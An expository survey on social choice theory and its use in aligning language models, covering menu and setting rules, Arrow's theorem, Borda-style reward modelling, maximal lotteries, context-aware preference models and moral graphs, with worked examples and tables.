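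The proof for the menu rule starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which rationality and strong Pareto make society's utility on each menu a weighted sum of individual utilities. To show that the weights are equal, we imagine one extra option for each person, which is as good for them as their favourite on the actual menu and as bad for everyone else as their least favourite. On a menu of just these options, people's situations are symmetric, and Peitler and Schlag show that society must be indifferent between the options. We then add the actual menu. Everything on it lies within each person's existing range of utilities, so society remains indifferent between the extra options. But the option that favours Ana scores Ana's weight, and the one that favours Ben scores Ben's, so their weights must be equal. We can then remove the extra options without changing the ranking of the rest. By menu-level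 IIA, the result holds even if no such options exist.

### The kindergarten case

Pearce describes a choice between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. Then a messenger explains that under x, those four children each get to choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth dies slowly of an illness that y would cure. Nobody's ranking has changed, but almost anyone would now choose y.

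Pearce used the case to attack the assumption that only rankings matter, not IIA, which excludes nothing when there are only two alternatives. Peitler and Schlag turn it into a case about IIA by adding four alternatives that are possible but not available. In z₁, only the first child dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. In z₂, z₃ and z₄, the only child who dies is the second, third and fourth respectively, and everyone else again gets 1,001 toys.

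Let e be the loss from having one toy fewer, on a scale where a child's own death is 0 and life with 1,001 toys is 1. We assume e is the same for every child.

| Rule and option | Each of the first four | Fifth child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu rule, x | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Menu rule, y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting rule, x | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Setting rule, y | 1 − e | 1 − e | 5(1 − e) |

The menu rule chooses x by four points to one. When x and y are the only options, losing a toy is the worst thing that can happen to each of the first four children, so it counts as much as the fifth child's death. The setting rule chooses y whenever e is below 0.2, which it surely is.

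A general weakness of the menu rule is that it takes account of intensity of preference only when the menu contains enough other options to show it. With two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gives one point to their favourite, so the rule is just majority voting.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where each side wants a fair share of what is achievable, and the setting rule for public policy. One of their policy examples is a monopolist that can either charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. They measure each group's benefit by how much more its members would have been willing to pay.

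| Group | Benefit with two prices | Benefit with one price |
|---|---|---|
| Students | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults | $61,250 | $80,000 |

The total in dollars is higher with one price. The setting rule scales each group's benefit from 0 for buying nothing to 1 for getting the product at cost, which is zero here. On this scale, moving from two prices to one lowers the students' benefit from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. Two prices are therefore better unless students make up less than about 29 percent of consumers. Under the menu rule, the larger group's preferred pricing would win.

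### Cycles across menus

The three-person majority cycle shows what giving up menu independence involves. Person 1 ranks abc, person 2 bca and person 3 cab. Suppose that, with all three options on the menu, person 1 gives b a utility of 0.3, person 2 gives c 0.5, and person 3 gives a 0.8. The menu rule produces these totals:

| Menu | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 1 | – | a |
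| b and c | – | 2 | 1 | b |
| a and c | 1 | – | 2 | c |
| a, b and c | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | a |

Every menu has a complete and transitive ranking, as rationality requires. But the choices from the three pairs form the same cycle as majority voting, and removing b from the full menu reverses the order of a and c. The cycle remains, but it now runs across menus rather than within one.

This exposes the group to a money pump, in which a trader charges it a small fee to exchange c for b, then b for a, then a for c.

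One reply is that if the group can reach all three options, the true menu is {a, b, c}, and the group will refuse the last exchange if it keeps to its ranking of that menu. This works if the group knows in advance which offers are coming. Otherwise it can use the setting rule, which uses the same scale on every occasion. If a, b and c are the only possible alternatives, the setting rule always ranks them acb, so the group chooses a over c even when b is unavailable and two of the three people prefer c. Peitler and Schlag favour the setting rule for policy partly because governments often face a series of yes-or-no decisions, which should be consistent over time.

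The menu rule lacks the path independence across menus that Arrow wanted from a social ordering. This may be tolerable in a one-off negotiation, but it is a serious drawback when the same people will face related choices again.

### Control of the menu

Under the menu rule, someone who can add options may be able to change the result by adding one that could not win. Suppose Ana prefers x and Ben prefers y. With only these two on the menu, each scores 1 and they tie. Ben then proposes z, which Ana would hate.

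| Option | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Next to z, Ana's preference for x over y looks small, and y wins easily. Neither person's preferences have changed.

This kind of manipulation has limits. In bargaining, Peitler and Schlag restrict the menu to options that everyone finds at least as good as having no agreement. If Ana would rather walk away than accept z, Ben can't use z to change the result. Adding options within everyone's existing range also has no effect, so a manipulator gains nothing by adding copies of an option. The Borda count lacks this protection, as the earlier example with c as a second wording of b showed. If everyone in that example sees a gap of only 0.01 between the two wordings, the menu rule gives a 3 points, b 2.03 and c 1.98, so a wins with or without the second wording. This helps when choosing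 between chatbot replies, which often include near-duplicates.

The setting rule shifts power to whoever decides which alternatives count as possible. Suppose the planner in the kindergarten case leaves out z₄, in which the fourth child dies. The worst outcome for that child is now y, with its 1,000 toys, so y scores 0 for that child instead of 1 − e. Its total drops to 4(1 − e), which is less than x's total of 4 however small e is. The right decision for the fifth child, according to the rule, therefore depends on whether the planner included the fourth child's possible death.

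Peitler and Schlag warn that if planners can tailor the context to each application, "almost any social choice can be justified", so they recommend choosing only between their two rules. This narrows the planner's discretion, but the two rules give opposite answers in the kindergarten case, and the setting rule still needs a list of possible alternatives. That list is easier to defend where the problem has natural limits, such as prices that can't fall below cost.

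### Why menu dependence is not enough

Sen's 1993 paper proves an extension of Arrow's theorem that requires no consistency between a society's choices. Sakamoto and Tadenuma state it for a fixed menu of at least three options and a rule that always chooses at least one of them. They assume that the rule never chooses y if everyone prefers an available x. They also assume a form of pairwise independence, meaning that if a group's preference for x over y is enough to get y rejected, it is enough however people rank the other options. The rule must then have a local dictator, who can exclude any option they like less than another on the menu.

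Different menus can have different local dictators. Sakamoto and Tadenuma suggest that this may be harmless, for example if the best expert on public health chooses among health policies and the best expert on transport chooses among transport policies. They prove that a condition linking choices from larger and smaller menus makes the same person dictator on every menu of three or more options.

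If we drop menu independence but keep pairwise IIA, Arrow's theorem applies to each menu separately, just as it applies to each context under local aggregation. The menu rule avoids the impossibility because it also breaks pairwise IIA within each menu. In the cycle example, a beats c on the full menu by 1.8 to 1.5. If person 3's utility for a were 0.3 instead of 0.8, c would win by 1.5 to 1.3, even though nobody's ranking of a and c would have changed. The rule uses b to measure how much better c is than a for person 3. Using a third option in this way would avoid the impossibility even if {a, b, c} were the only menu anyone ever faced, so dividing decisions by menu contributes nothing.

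### What third options reveal

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) weakens pairwise IIA directly and needs only rankings. Its condition requires the social order of x and y to be the same in two profiles if each person's order of x and y, and the number of alternatives they rank between them, are the same in both. That number can therefore count as a sign of how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

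To see why it might be such a sign, suppose an observer can't distinguish three alternatives in advance and treats a person's utilities for them as random draws. If z falls between x and y, then x and y have the highest and lowest of the three utilities. Otherwise, x and y are next to each other in the person's ranking, and the gap between their utilities is smaller on average.

Maskin's condition still rules out spoilers, candidates who change the winner by splitting another candidate's support. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25 percent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35 percent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If the 25 percent move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins. Nobody ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich before or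 after the change, so plurality voting violates Maskin's condition by reversing their order.

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and a mild consistency requirement. The consistency requirement is that if separate populations all produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also come first when they vote together. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters.

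The Borda count is closely related to relative utilitarianism. If everyone's utilities are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the two methods give the same ranking. Relative utilitarianism requires information about the actual spacing, while the Borda count in effect assumes that the spacing is even. This assumption is poor when an observer can see that two of the options are nearly identical. Sen had made a similar point about Borda-type rules: many alternatives can fit into a small interval, and a large interval may be empty by chance.

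Pearce argues that any reasonable observer needs information of this kind. If an observer has consistent beliefs and preferences, respects unanimity and treats people symmetrically, but learns only their rankings, Arrow's theorem implies that the observer must violate pairwise IIA. Pearce therefore interprets the theorem as showing that the rankings pairwise IIA excludes always have some informational value.

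Pearce mentions an example from Piotr Dworczak, based on the Judgement of Solomon. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon adds a third option, cutting the baby in half. Woman 1 would rather let Woman 2 have the baby than see it cut in half, while Woman 2 would rather see it cut in half than let Woman 1 have it. Solomon gives the baby to Woman 1. If their attitudes to the third option had been swapped, he would have given it to Woman 2. Each woman prefers to have the baby herself in both cases, so Solomon rightly violates pairwise IIA.

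But the Borda count would give the baby to Woman 2, by 3 points to 2. So would relative utilitarianism, because giving the baby to Woman 2 is her best outcome and only a middling one for Woman 1. Solomon reaches the opposite answer because he uses the rankings as evidence of who the mother is, while in both formulas they serve as evidence of how much each woman would lose.

### Equal scales and fair comparisons

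Relative utilitarianism gives everyone the same range from best to worst, whatever is at stake for them. In a second version of the kindergarten case, the first four children say they guess x would be better and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says that x would cause a deep personal crisis. If x and y are the only options, the four still outvote the fifth. A wider set of options helps if it contains something comparably terrible for everyone. Even then, treating one person's best and worst outcomes as equal to another's is a value judgment, as the earlier example of cheap food and caviar shows.

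Pearce credits Clifford Hildreth in 1953 with the reply that any rule without a dictator already compares people whenever it settles a disagreement between them. Majority voting does so by giving each person one vote. Equal scaling at least makes the comparison explicit, and it extends the idea of an equal vote to cases where people can express more than a ranking. This is a good defence of equal scaling as a voting rule, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find out which option does people the most good.

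The utilities may also reflect people's attitudes to risk rather than how much they care about the outcomes. In the cycle example, person 3's utility of 0.8 for *a* means that they would find *a* for certain as good as an 80 percent chance of *c* and a 20 percent chance of *b*. A more cautious person would demand better odds of *c*, and so would have a higher utility for *a* without caring any more about the outcomes. For this reason, Maskin objects to using attitudes to risk in decisions that involve no risk, such as elections.

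People can also gain by exaggerating. On the full menu, a wins with 1.8 points, although it is person 2's last choice. If person 2 claims that c is as good as b, c's score rises from 1.5 to 2 and c wins. Under the menu rule, a person can't gain this way when there are only two options, because their favourite already gets the full point.

A sum of utilities also doesn't depend on how they are distributed. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get a utility of 1 from an item that only one of them can have. Giving it to either of them scores 1, and so does tossing a coin, since each then has a 50% chance of getting it. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss equal to giving Ana the item, although most people would think the coin toss fairer. Weighting Ana and Ben differently wouldn't help, because under expected utility theory a lottery is never better than all of its possible outcomes.

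## How methods for language models aggregate within contexts

Relative utilitarianism requires information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Developers of language models mostly have comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, which don't record the strength of a preference. Their training methods still combine conflicting preferences, each by its own rule, and each rule must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions.

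### Reward models and the Borda count

A reward model gives each reply one score, even when people's judgments depend on something the model can't observe. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". It may be the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following or the day of the week. The term covers some of the groups and situations distinguished earlier, but also human error. The paper proves that standard reward modelling combines judgments across hidden contexts according to the Borda count.

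In this result, an alternative's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins when it is compared with every other alternative equally often. If people have complete rankings, this score gives the same order as the points used so far, because an alternative gets one point from each person for every alternative that the person ranks below it.

The proof looks at the scores that fit the data best. If reply a wins more often overall than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins must therefore add up to its actual wins:

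Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here r(a) is the score of a, P(a beats b) is the share of judgments that favour a over b, and both sums run over all the other replies. A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its left-hand side is larger. Its right-hand side must then be larger too, and that side is what the Borda count measures. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, so that a best fit always exists. It doesn't change the order.)

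The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any reply any score. Under these assumptions, reward modelling violates IIA but meets Arrow's other conditions. Real training does not fully meet any of these assumptions. If developers compare some pairs more often than others, those pairs have more influence on the fitted scores, and the resulting ranking can differ from Borda's.

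*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the violation of IIA with the earlier five-person example, in which the Borda winner depends on whether a third option is available. Three people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives red a score of about 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. It therefore predicts that red beats blue 58 percent of the time, although only two of the five people prefer red to blue. Without green, blue wins by three to two.

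The Borda count also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The others may need the grant to afford college. Reward modelling favours the majority's preference, so the chatbot leaves the information out.

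Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes, and each of them gains 1 unit of utility when the chatbot leaves out the grant. If each low-income user loses 10, the average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. If each loses only 2, the average is +0.4, so the chatbot should leave it out. The comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, however much data it has. These methods can recover it in special cases, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every alternative.

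They also tested what happens when developers merge two contexts. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged half of the comparisons by how helpful and honest the replies were and half by how harmless they were. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both halves together. They gave each model pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

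| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply and judges it by the low end. A reply that scores very badly in one context therefore does poorly overall, even if it scores well in the other. The method doesn't need to know which quality each annotator was judging, but the developer has to decide that caution is the right way to settle the conflict.

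### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries. This is the rule that Brandl and Brandt applied to four budget proposals in the earlier example. Let m(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery that gives each alternative a the probability p(a) is maximal if, for every alternative b,

Σ_a p(a) m(a, b) ≥ 0

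No alternative beats the lottery on average. If one alternative beats all the others in pairwise votes, it gets probability 1. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In the budget example, B beat C by 10 votes, C beat A by 10 and A beat B by 40, so A, B and C get probabilities in the ratio 10 : 10 : 40, or one-sixth, one-sixth and two-thirds.

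A language model can learn such a lottery without a reward model. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from 2023, two models each write a reply and the annotators' preferences determine which is better. The goal of training is a model that no opponent can beat more than half of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this model's replies form a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

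Researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by asking it for its favourite colour. They trained one copy with a reward model and another with a method related to Nash learning, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population.

| Simulated preferences | With a reward model | With the maximal-lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| Three prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue |
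| The same people, with green added as above | Red | Blue |
| A majority cycle among three colours | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the cycle, the three colours were equally popular, and the reward model favoured green only by chance in training. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make such results less extreme, but only by pulling the model back towards its original behaviour, which nobody voted for.

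Maximal lotteries violate Arrow's social ordering condition, because the collective preferences behind them can form a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that these lotteries satisfy independence "in a probabilistic sense", meaning that the comparison between two lotteries depends only on people's preferences among the options in those lotteries. An option's chances can still change when the other options change. In their cycle, red and blue each have a one-third chance, but if green is removed, red beats blue by two to one and wins with certainty. The second row of the table covers only the easier case, in which blue beats every other option.

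### Enforcing unanimity in training

A reward model with too little flexibility can also violate weak Pareto. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. They build on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues to study when a reward model can prefer one reply to another that every principle ranks higher.

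Their simplest example has one voter and three replies, each described by two numbers. With values chosen to fit their conditions, it looks like this:

| Reply | Features | Voter's score (half the first feature plus the second) | Approximate fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.1 |

The voter prefers c to b, but the reward model ranks b higher. Its reward is a weighted sum of the two features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. Reply a differs greatly from the other two, mainly in the first feature, so the model fits best with nearly all its weight on that feature, and it gets the small difference between b and c wrong. This can also happen without an imposed limit. When voters disagree, large weights make the model's predictions confidently wrong for some of them, which also keeps the weights small.

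Hollender and Kraiczy show that weak Pareto can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. For weighted sums, they show that it holds in an idealized setting where the comparisons point equally in all directions and the replies in each pair are equally far apart. This suggests that developers could protect unanimous judgments by choosing which replies to compare. But even in that setting, the reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Their counterexamples also don't show how often large models break weak Pareto in practice.

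Another way to get guarantees is to hold a separate vote on each query. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers queries with two possible replies and people whose utilities are weighted sums of the same features. If support for a reply never counts against it, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, because a false vote can only make that query turn out worse for the voter and doesn't affect any other query. If everyone has the same preferences, they also get their favourite outcome. This purely local aggregation avoids Arrow's theorem because each query has only two replies. As described earlier, however, the results can form a cycle across queries that share replies, and they can add up to a combination of replies that everyone likes less than another combination.

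### Choosing a context and judging within it

These methods leave the context hidden or take each query as given. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) make the context explicit in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They note that annotators often agree on only about 65 percent of comparisons, and argue that unclear questions are part of the reason. They borrow a distinction from Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most judgments about replies aren't basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

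Their method has two steps. The system first identifies a context, which may be a sentence about what matters, a description of the situation or a profile of the user. It then scores the replies for that context. If several contexts are possible, it averages their scores according to how likely each one is:

u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) u(x, z, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, and p(z | x) is the probability that context z lies behind the prompt.

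Pitis and colleagues use this formula to divide the model's errors into two parts. Let D be the true difference in utility between two replies and E the model's estimate of it, with D_z and E_z for the same quantities in context z. Let p(z) be the true probability of context z, given the prompt, and q(z) the model's estimate. Then

|D − E| ≤ Σ_z p(z) |D_z − E_z| + Σ_z |E_z| |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum measures the model's error in evaluating replies when the context is given. The second measures its error in predicting the context, with more weight on contexts where its evaluations of the replies differ greatly.

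The formula is simpler if there is one true context, c, and the model guesses one context, g:

|D_c − E_g| ≤ |D_c − E_c| + |E_c − E_g|

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and a technical reply is 2 points better for them than a plain one. The model would estimate this difference at 1.5 points for a user it identified as a doctor, but it misidentifies the user as a patient and estimates −1. The total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging what doctors want and 2.5 from misjudging who is asking.

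This bound holds however one divides the contexts, so it can't show that dividing them is worthwhile. With no contexts, the whole error falls in the first part. With a context as specific as "the preferred response is this one", judging becomes trivial and the only difficulty is finding the context. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts lie between these extremes, where one description clears up many comparisons.

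To test the second step, they created a dataset of more than 20,000 paired judgments. Both judgments in a pair have the same prompt and replies but opposite preferences, so a model can do no better than guess without the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply is better if the essay should use facts about nutrition and history, and the second is better if it should discuss the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the dataset. In a check of 100 samples for each type of context, people agreed with the labels 97 percent of the time for criteria and 95 percent for scenarios.

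| Model | Accuracy with a stated criterion | Accuracy with a described scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, trained on the reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The trained model has an advantage here because its training examples came from the same process as the test. It also improved on a separate dataset, from 67.9 to 78.7 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0 percent. But it did not always follow the context. When the researchers asked for deliberately bad replies, a model that followed the context should have reversed nearly all the usual preferences. The trained model still matched them 51.8 percent of the time, down from 64.8 percent before training.

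The results on real conversations suggest that finding the context is the harder step. On a sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the trained model predicted 77.2 percent of choices without any context. Adding a context that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and replies raised this only to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4's input also included which reply the person had chosen, the figure rose to 90.9 percent. That context could give away the answer, so this figure is an upper bound on realistic accuracy. Information about the user also helped. Across five invented user profiles, accuracy averaged 52.8 percent with no profile, 76.2 percent with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices and 80.3 percent with the true profile.

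### What the average over contexts assumes

If a context is detailed enough that everyone in it agrees, no aggregation is needed within it. The remaining disagreement is about the probabilities p(z | x), which determine how much each context counts. If people still disagree within a context, training a reward model on their comparisons combines their views much as before, and IIA is again the condition that fails.

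The method aggregates utilities across contexts, so it falls outside Arrow's framework, which uses rankings. Pitis and colleagues assume expected utility, which lets them average the utilities from different contexts. They acknowledge that standard reward modelling doesn't average utilities this way. They present the choice of rule as an advantage of their approach, because once the contexts are explicit, a developer can average utilities, use the Borda count or let a chosen "jury" of contexts vote.

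In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students' loss of 10 probably wouldn't appear in the data, though the average would protect them if it did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5 points means someone picks the better reply 99.3 percent of the time, and a gap of 10 points means 99.995 percent, a difference that is hard to detect in ordinary datasets. The gap also measures only how reliably someone chooses a reply, and a person can always pick the shorter reply without caring much about length. When contexts stand for different people, the average also compares utilities between people.

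### Later work on context-aware rewards

Several papers from 2026 address the parts of this method that were weakest in 2024. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) draws the reversed pairs from a different source, replies that fail to follow their prompt. For each failed reply, the method finds a second prompt that the reply would have satisfied. The correct reply is preferred under the first prompt, and the failed reply is preferred under the second. The reversed pairs help most when the second prompt matches what the failed reply did, but too many of them reduce performance on an instruction-following test.

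*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether reward models use a person's earlier choices. It reverses some of these choices, so that the dataset's rules favour the other reply, and counts how often the model's prediction also changes. This is a stricter test than accuracy, because a model can predict many choices correctly by favouring replies that most people like. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) prevents this by comparing replies of equal general quality that differ only in how well they suit the user, and leading reward models had difficulty with these comparisons.

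*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses the missing information about how strong people's preferences are. It found that choices alone aren't enough for a model to adapt to a new person's preferences, but adding the time people take to choose makes this possible. Response times are a step towards the cardinal information that averaging needs, although they don't put different people's preferences on a common scale.

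Other work changes how contexts are defined. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains one model for several audiences, with a separate reward for each. It learns the rewards from examples of human writing instead of comparisons, and builds them from a few named features that people can inspect. It therefore aggregates locally by audience, and the developer chooses the audiences. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) instead derive contexts from people's judgments. Their system groups scenarios in which people's verdicts on an action follow a similar pattern, then looks for features that explain the groups. Two scenarios can share a context even if people are evenly divided in both, so grouping them does not resolve the disagreement.

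### Moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collect values instead of preferences about replies. They define a value as a set of things someone pays attention to when making a choice, where paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. Their process has five steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question. It turns the result into a "values card", a short list of what to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, mentions signs of genuine interest and chances to guide someone towards their passions.
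2. The system merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one value to another in a particular context. Participants judge whether the person became wiser.
4. If a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. The values and arrows form a "moral graph".
5. PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages, scores the values in each context.

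Here, one value is wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what was important about the other value or balances it with further concerns. For a question about a child who refuses to do homework, participants judged igniting curiosity to be a wiser way to motivate the child than instilling discipline. They didn't rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, which they saw as a different concern.

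Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three questions, about abortion, parenting and the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent agreed that the position of their value was fair.

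This is good evidence that people can accept seeing their own value ranked below another, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the replies of a chatbot that followed the graph. The interview can also lose part of what people want. One participant who opposed abortion accepted a card about religious adherence on condition that the AI would apply it only to Christians, but the card didn't include that condition. The interviewing chatbot had answered that the card would guide only the participant's own conversations, although the study was meant to find shared values.

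### How the graph is scored

The arrows come from majority votes on pairs of values, so they can form a cycle. This happened once in the study, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in that cycle when they combined the results. They expect cycles where people are in a straightforward contest for power, and for those cases they suggest separate personalized models or another method, such as voting. But majority votes on pairs produced the cycle, so a different voting rule would need its own justification.

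PageRank gives a complete ranking even when the arrows don't. Each value starts with the same number of points and passes most of its points to the values judged wiser than it, so being judged wiser than a highly rated value counts for more. Klingefjord and colleagues think this helps expertise emerge. In the abortion scenario, the value most common among participants who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank scores as more judgments came in and slipped slightly in a count of direct votes, though this result covers only one value in one scenario.

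PageRank violates IIA and can also violate weak Pareto. Suppose a majority judges x wiser than both p and q, and judges both y and z wiser than x. Each value starts with 1 point and passes on 85 percent of its points (the usual share in PageRank), split equally among the values its arrows lead to.

| Value | Arrows lead to | Points |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | x | 1 each |
| x | y and z | 1 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.7 |
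| y and z | – | 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 / 2 ≈ 2.15 each |

Value x wins, although a majority considers two other values wiser than x. It would still win if all those judgments were unanimous. If people instead judged p and q wiser than x, y would overtake x, even though nobody had changed their view of x against y.

The violation of weak Pareto depends on missing comparisons. If participants had also compared p and q with y and z, and judged y and z wiser, y and z would have come out on top. Missing comparisons are normal in this process. Participants judged three stories each, or about 1,500 judgments overall, while 85 values form 3,570 pairs. Many of those pairs belong to different questions, but the organizers' choice of comparisons can still affect which value wins.

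### Whether richer information avoids the impossibility

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that information about how values fit together may overcome the "impasses" of social choice theory, but they leave the idea for later work. They quote Sen's view that Arrow's theorem shows the need for a broader base of information. Sen's best-known remedy was to compare people's utilities, which a moral graph doesn't do.

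A judgment that one value is wiser than another is a comparison of two alternatives. If a context has at least three values and people may rank them by wisdom in any way, Arrow's theorem applies to these rankings just as it applies to preferences. Recording the context doesn't change this, since the theorem applies within a single context. Recording that one value balances two others doesn't avoid the impossibility either, because a rule that meets IIA can already use such facts when it decides how to treat each pair.

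The suggestion is more promising as a claim about which disagreements occur in practice. People who want different things may still agree about which changes in outlook are improvements. Their judgments about which values are wiser might then share enough structure to avoid cycles, as single-peaked preferences do. A new value can also settle a particular dispute. If half the participants favour honesty and half favour tact, but everyone considers respect for the other person wiser than either, the group can choose respect without ranking the other two.

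Finding only one cycle among 100 arrows is weak evidence for this idea, because a graph with few arrows has few opportunities for cycles. GPT-4 also chose which values to connect and was instructed to write stories that made each change look like a gain in wisdom. In a stronger test, people would compare every pair of values in one context, in both directions and without a story. If cycles stayed rare, that would be a good reason to use the majority ranking where it exists, though there would still be no rule that works for every profile.

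### After the moral graph

The 2024 study did not train a model. In a demonstration, its researchers prompted GPT-4 to look up suitable values in the graph and use them in its replies. They also outlined two ways to train on the graph. Annotators or an AI could rate replies by how well they follow the winning value, or a reward model could learn directly from the order of the values.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation named on the study, later released *WiseLLama-8B*. According to the model card, the institute fine-tuned this small Llama model on artificial conversations about values. The institute's *Research Applications* page describes a related project to train an open model on a large synthetic moral graph. Both projects make it easier to cover many situations, but neither tests whether a graph built from people's own judgments leads to replies that those people endorse.

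Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, treat the values card as one example of a broader class they call "thick models of value". These models record why someone cares about something and how that person's values support one another. A bare ranking doesn't show whether a preference is a considered commitment, an impulse or an addiction, and a written principle such as "be helpful" leaves open whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They also extend the approach from chatbots to markets and public institutions. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They propose ways for groups to exchange reasons and find more comprehensive values, but no general rule for cases where people still disagree after hearing the reasons.

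## What is lost in generality when contexts are decided separately

Aggregating preferences separately in each context leaves some questions open, even when the rule for each context works well. Several decisions may apply to the same product, so people care about how those decisions combine. A request may fit two contexts, or none that anyone has considered. An AI system that acts over a long period may have to weigh a gain in one context against a loss in another.

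### A package that everyone ranks last

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must decide what a chatbot adds to its medical answers. It can add links to sources, a worked example and a safety warning. Each package of additions is written as three digits in that order, so 110 means sources and an example but no warning. All three like having two additions best and think that three make an answer too long to read. They rank the eight packages as follows, from best to worst.

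| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | 110, 101, 011, 001, 100, 010, 000, 111 |
| Ben | 101, 011, 110, 010, 100, 001, 000, 111 |
| Cleo | 011, 110, 101, 100, 010, 001, 000, 111 |

If the three voters decide on each addition separately, and each votes for only the additions in their favourite package, every addition passes two to one. The result is 111, which all three rank last. The rankings come from a 2000 paper on referendums by Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou, which Lang and Xia (2016) discuss in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*.

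Ana votes against the warning only because she expects the answer to include the other two additions. If either were missing, she would want the warning, but her ballot doesn't record this. Filling in the ballots differently may not help. Each person wants any given addition in three of the four possible combinations of the other two, so if they all voted for what they would usually want, 111 would win unanimously.

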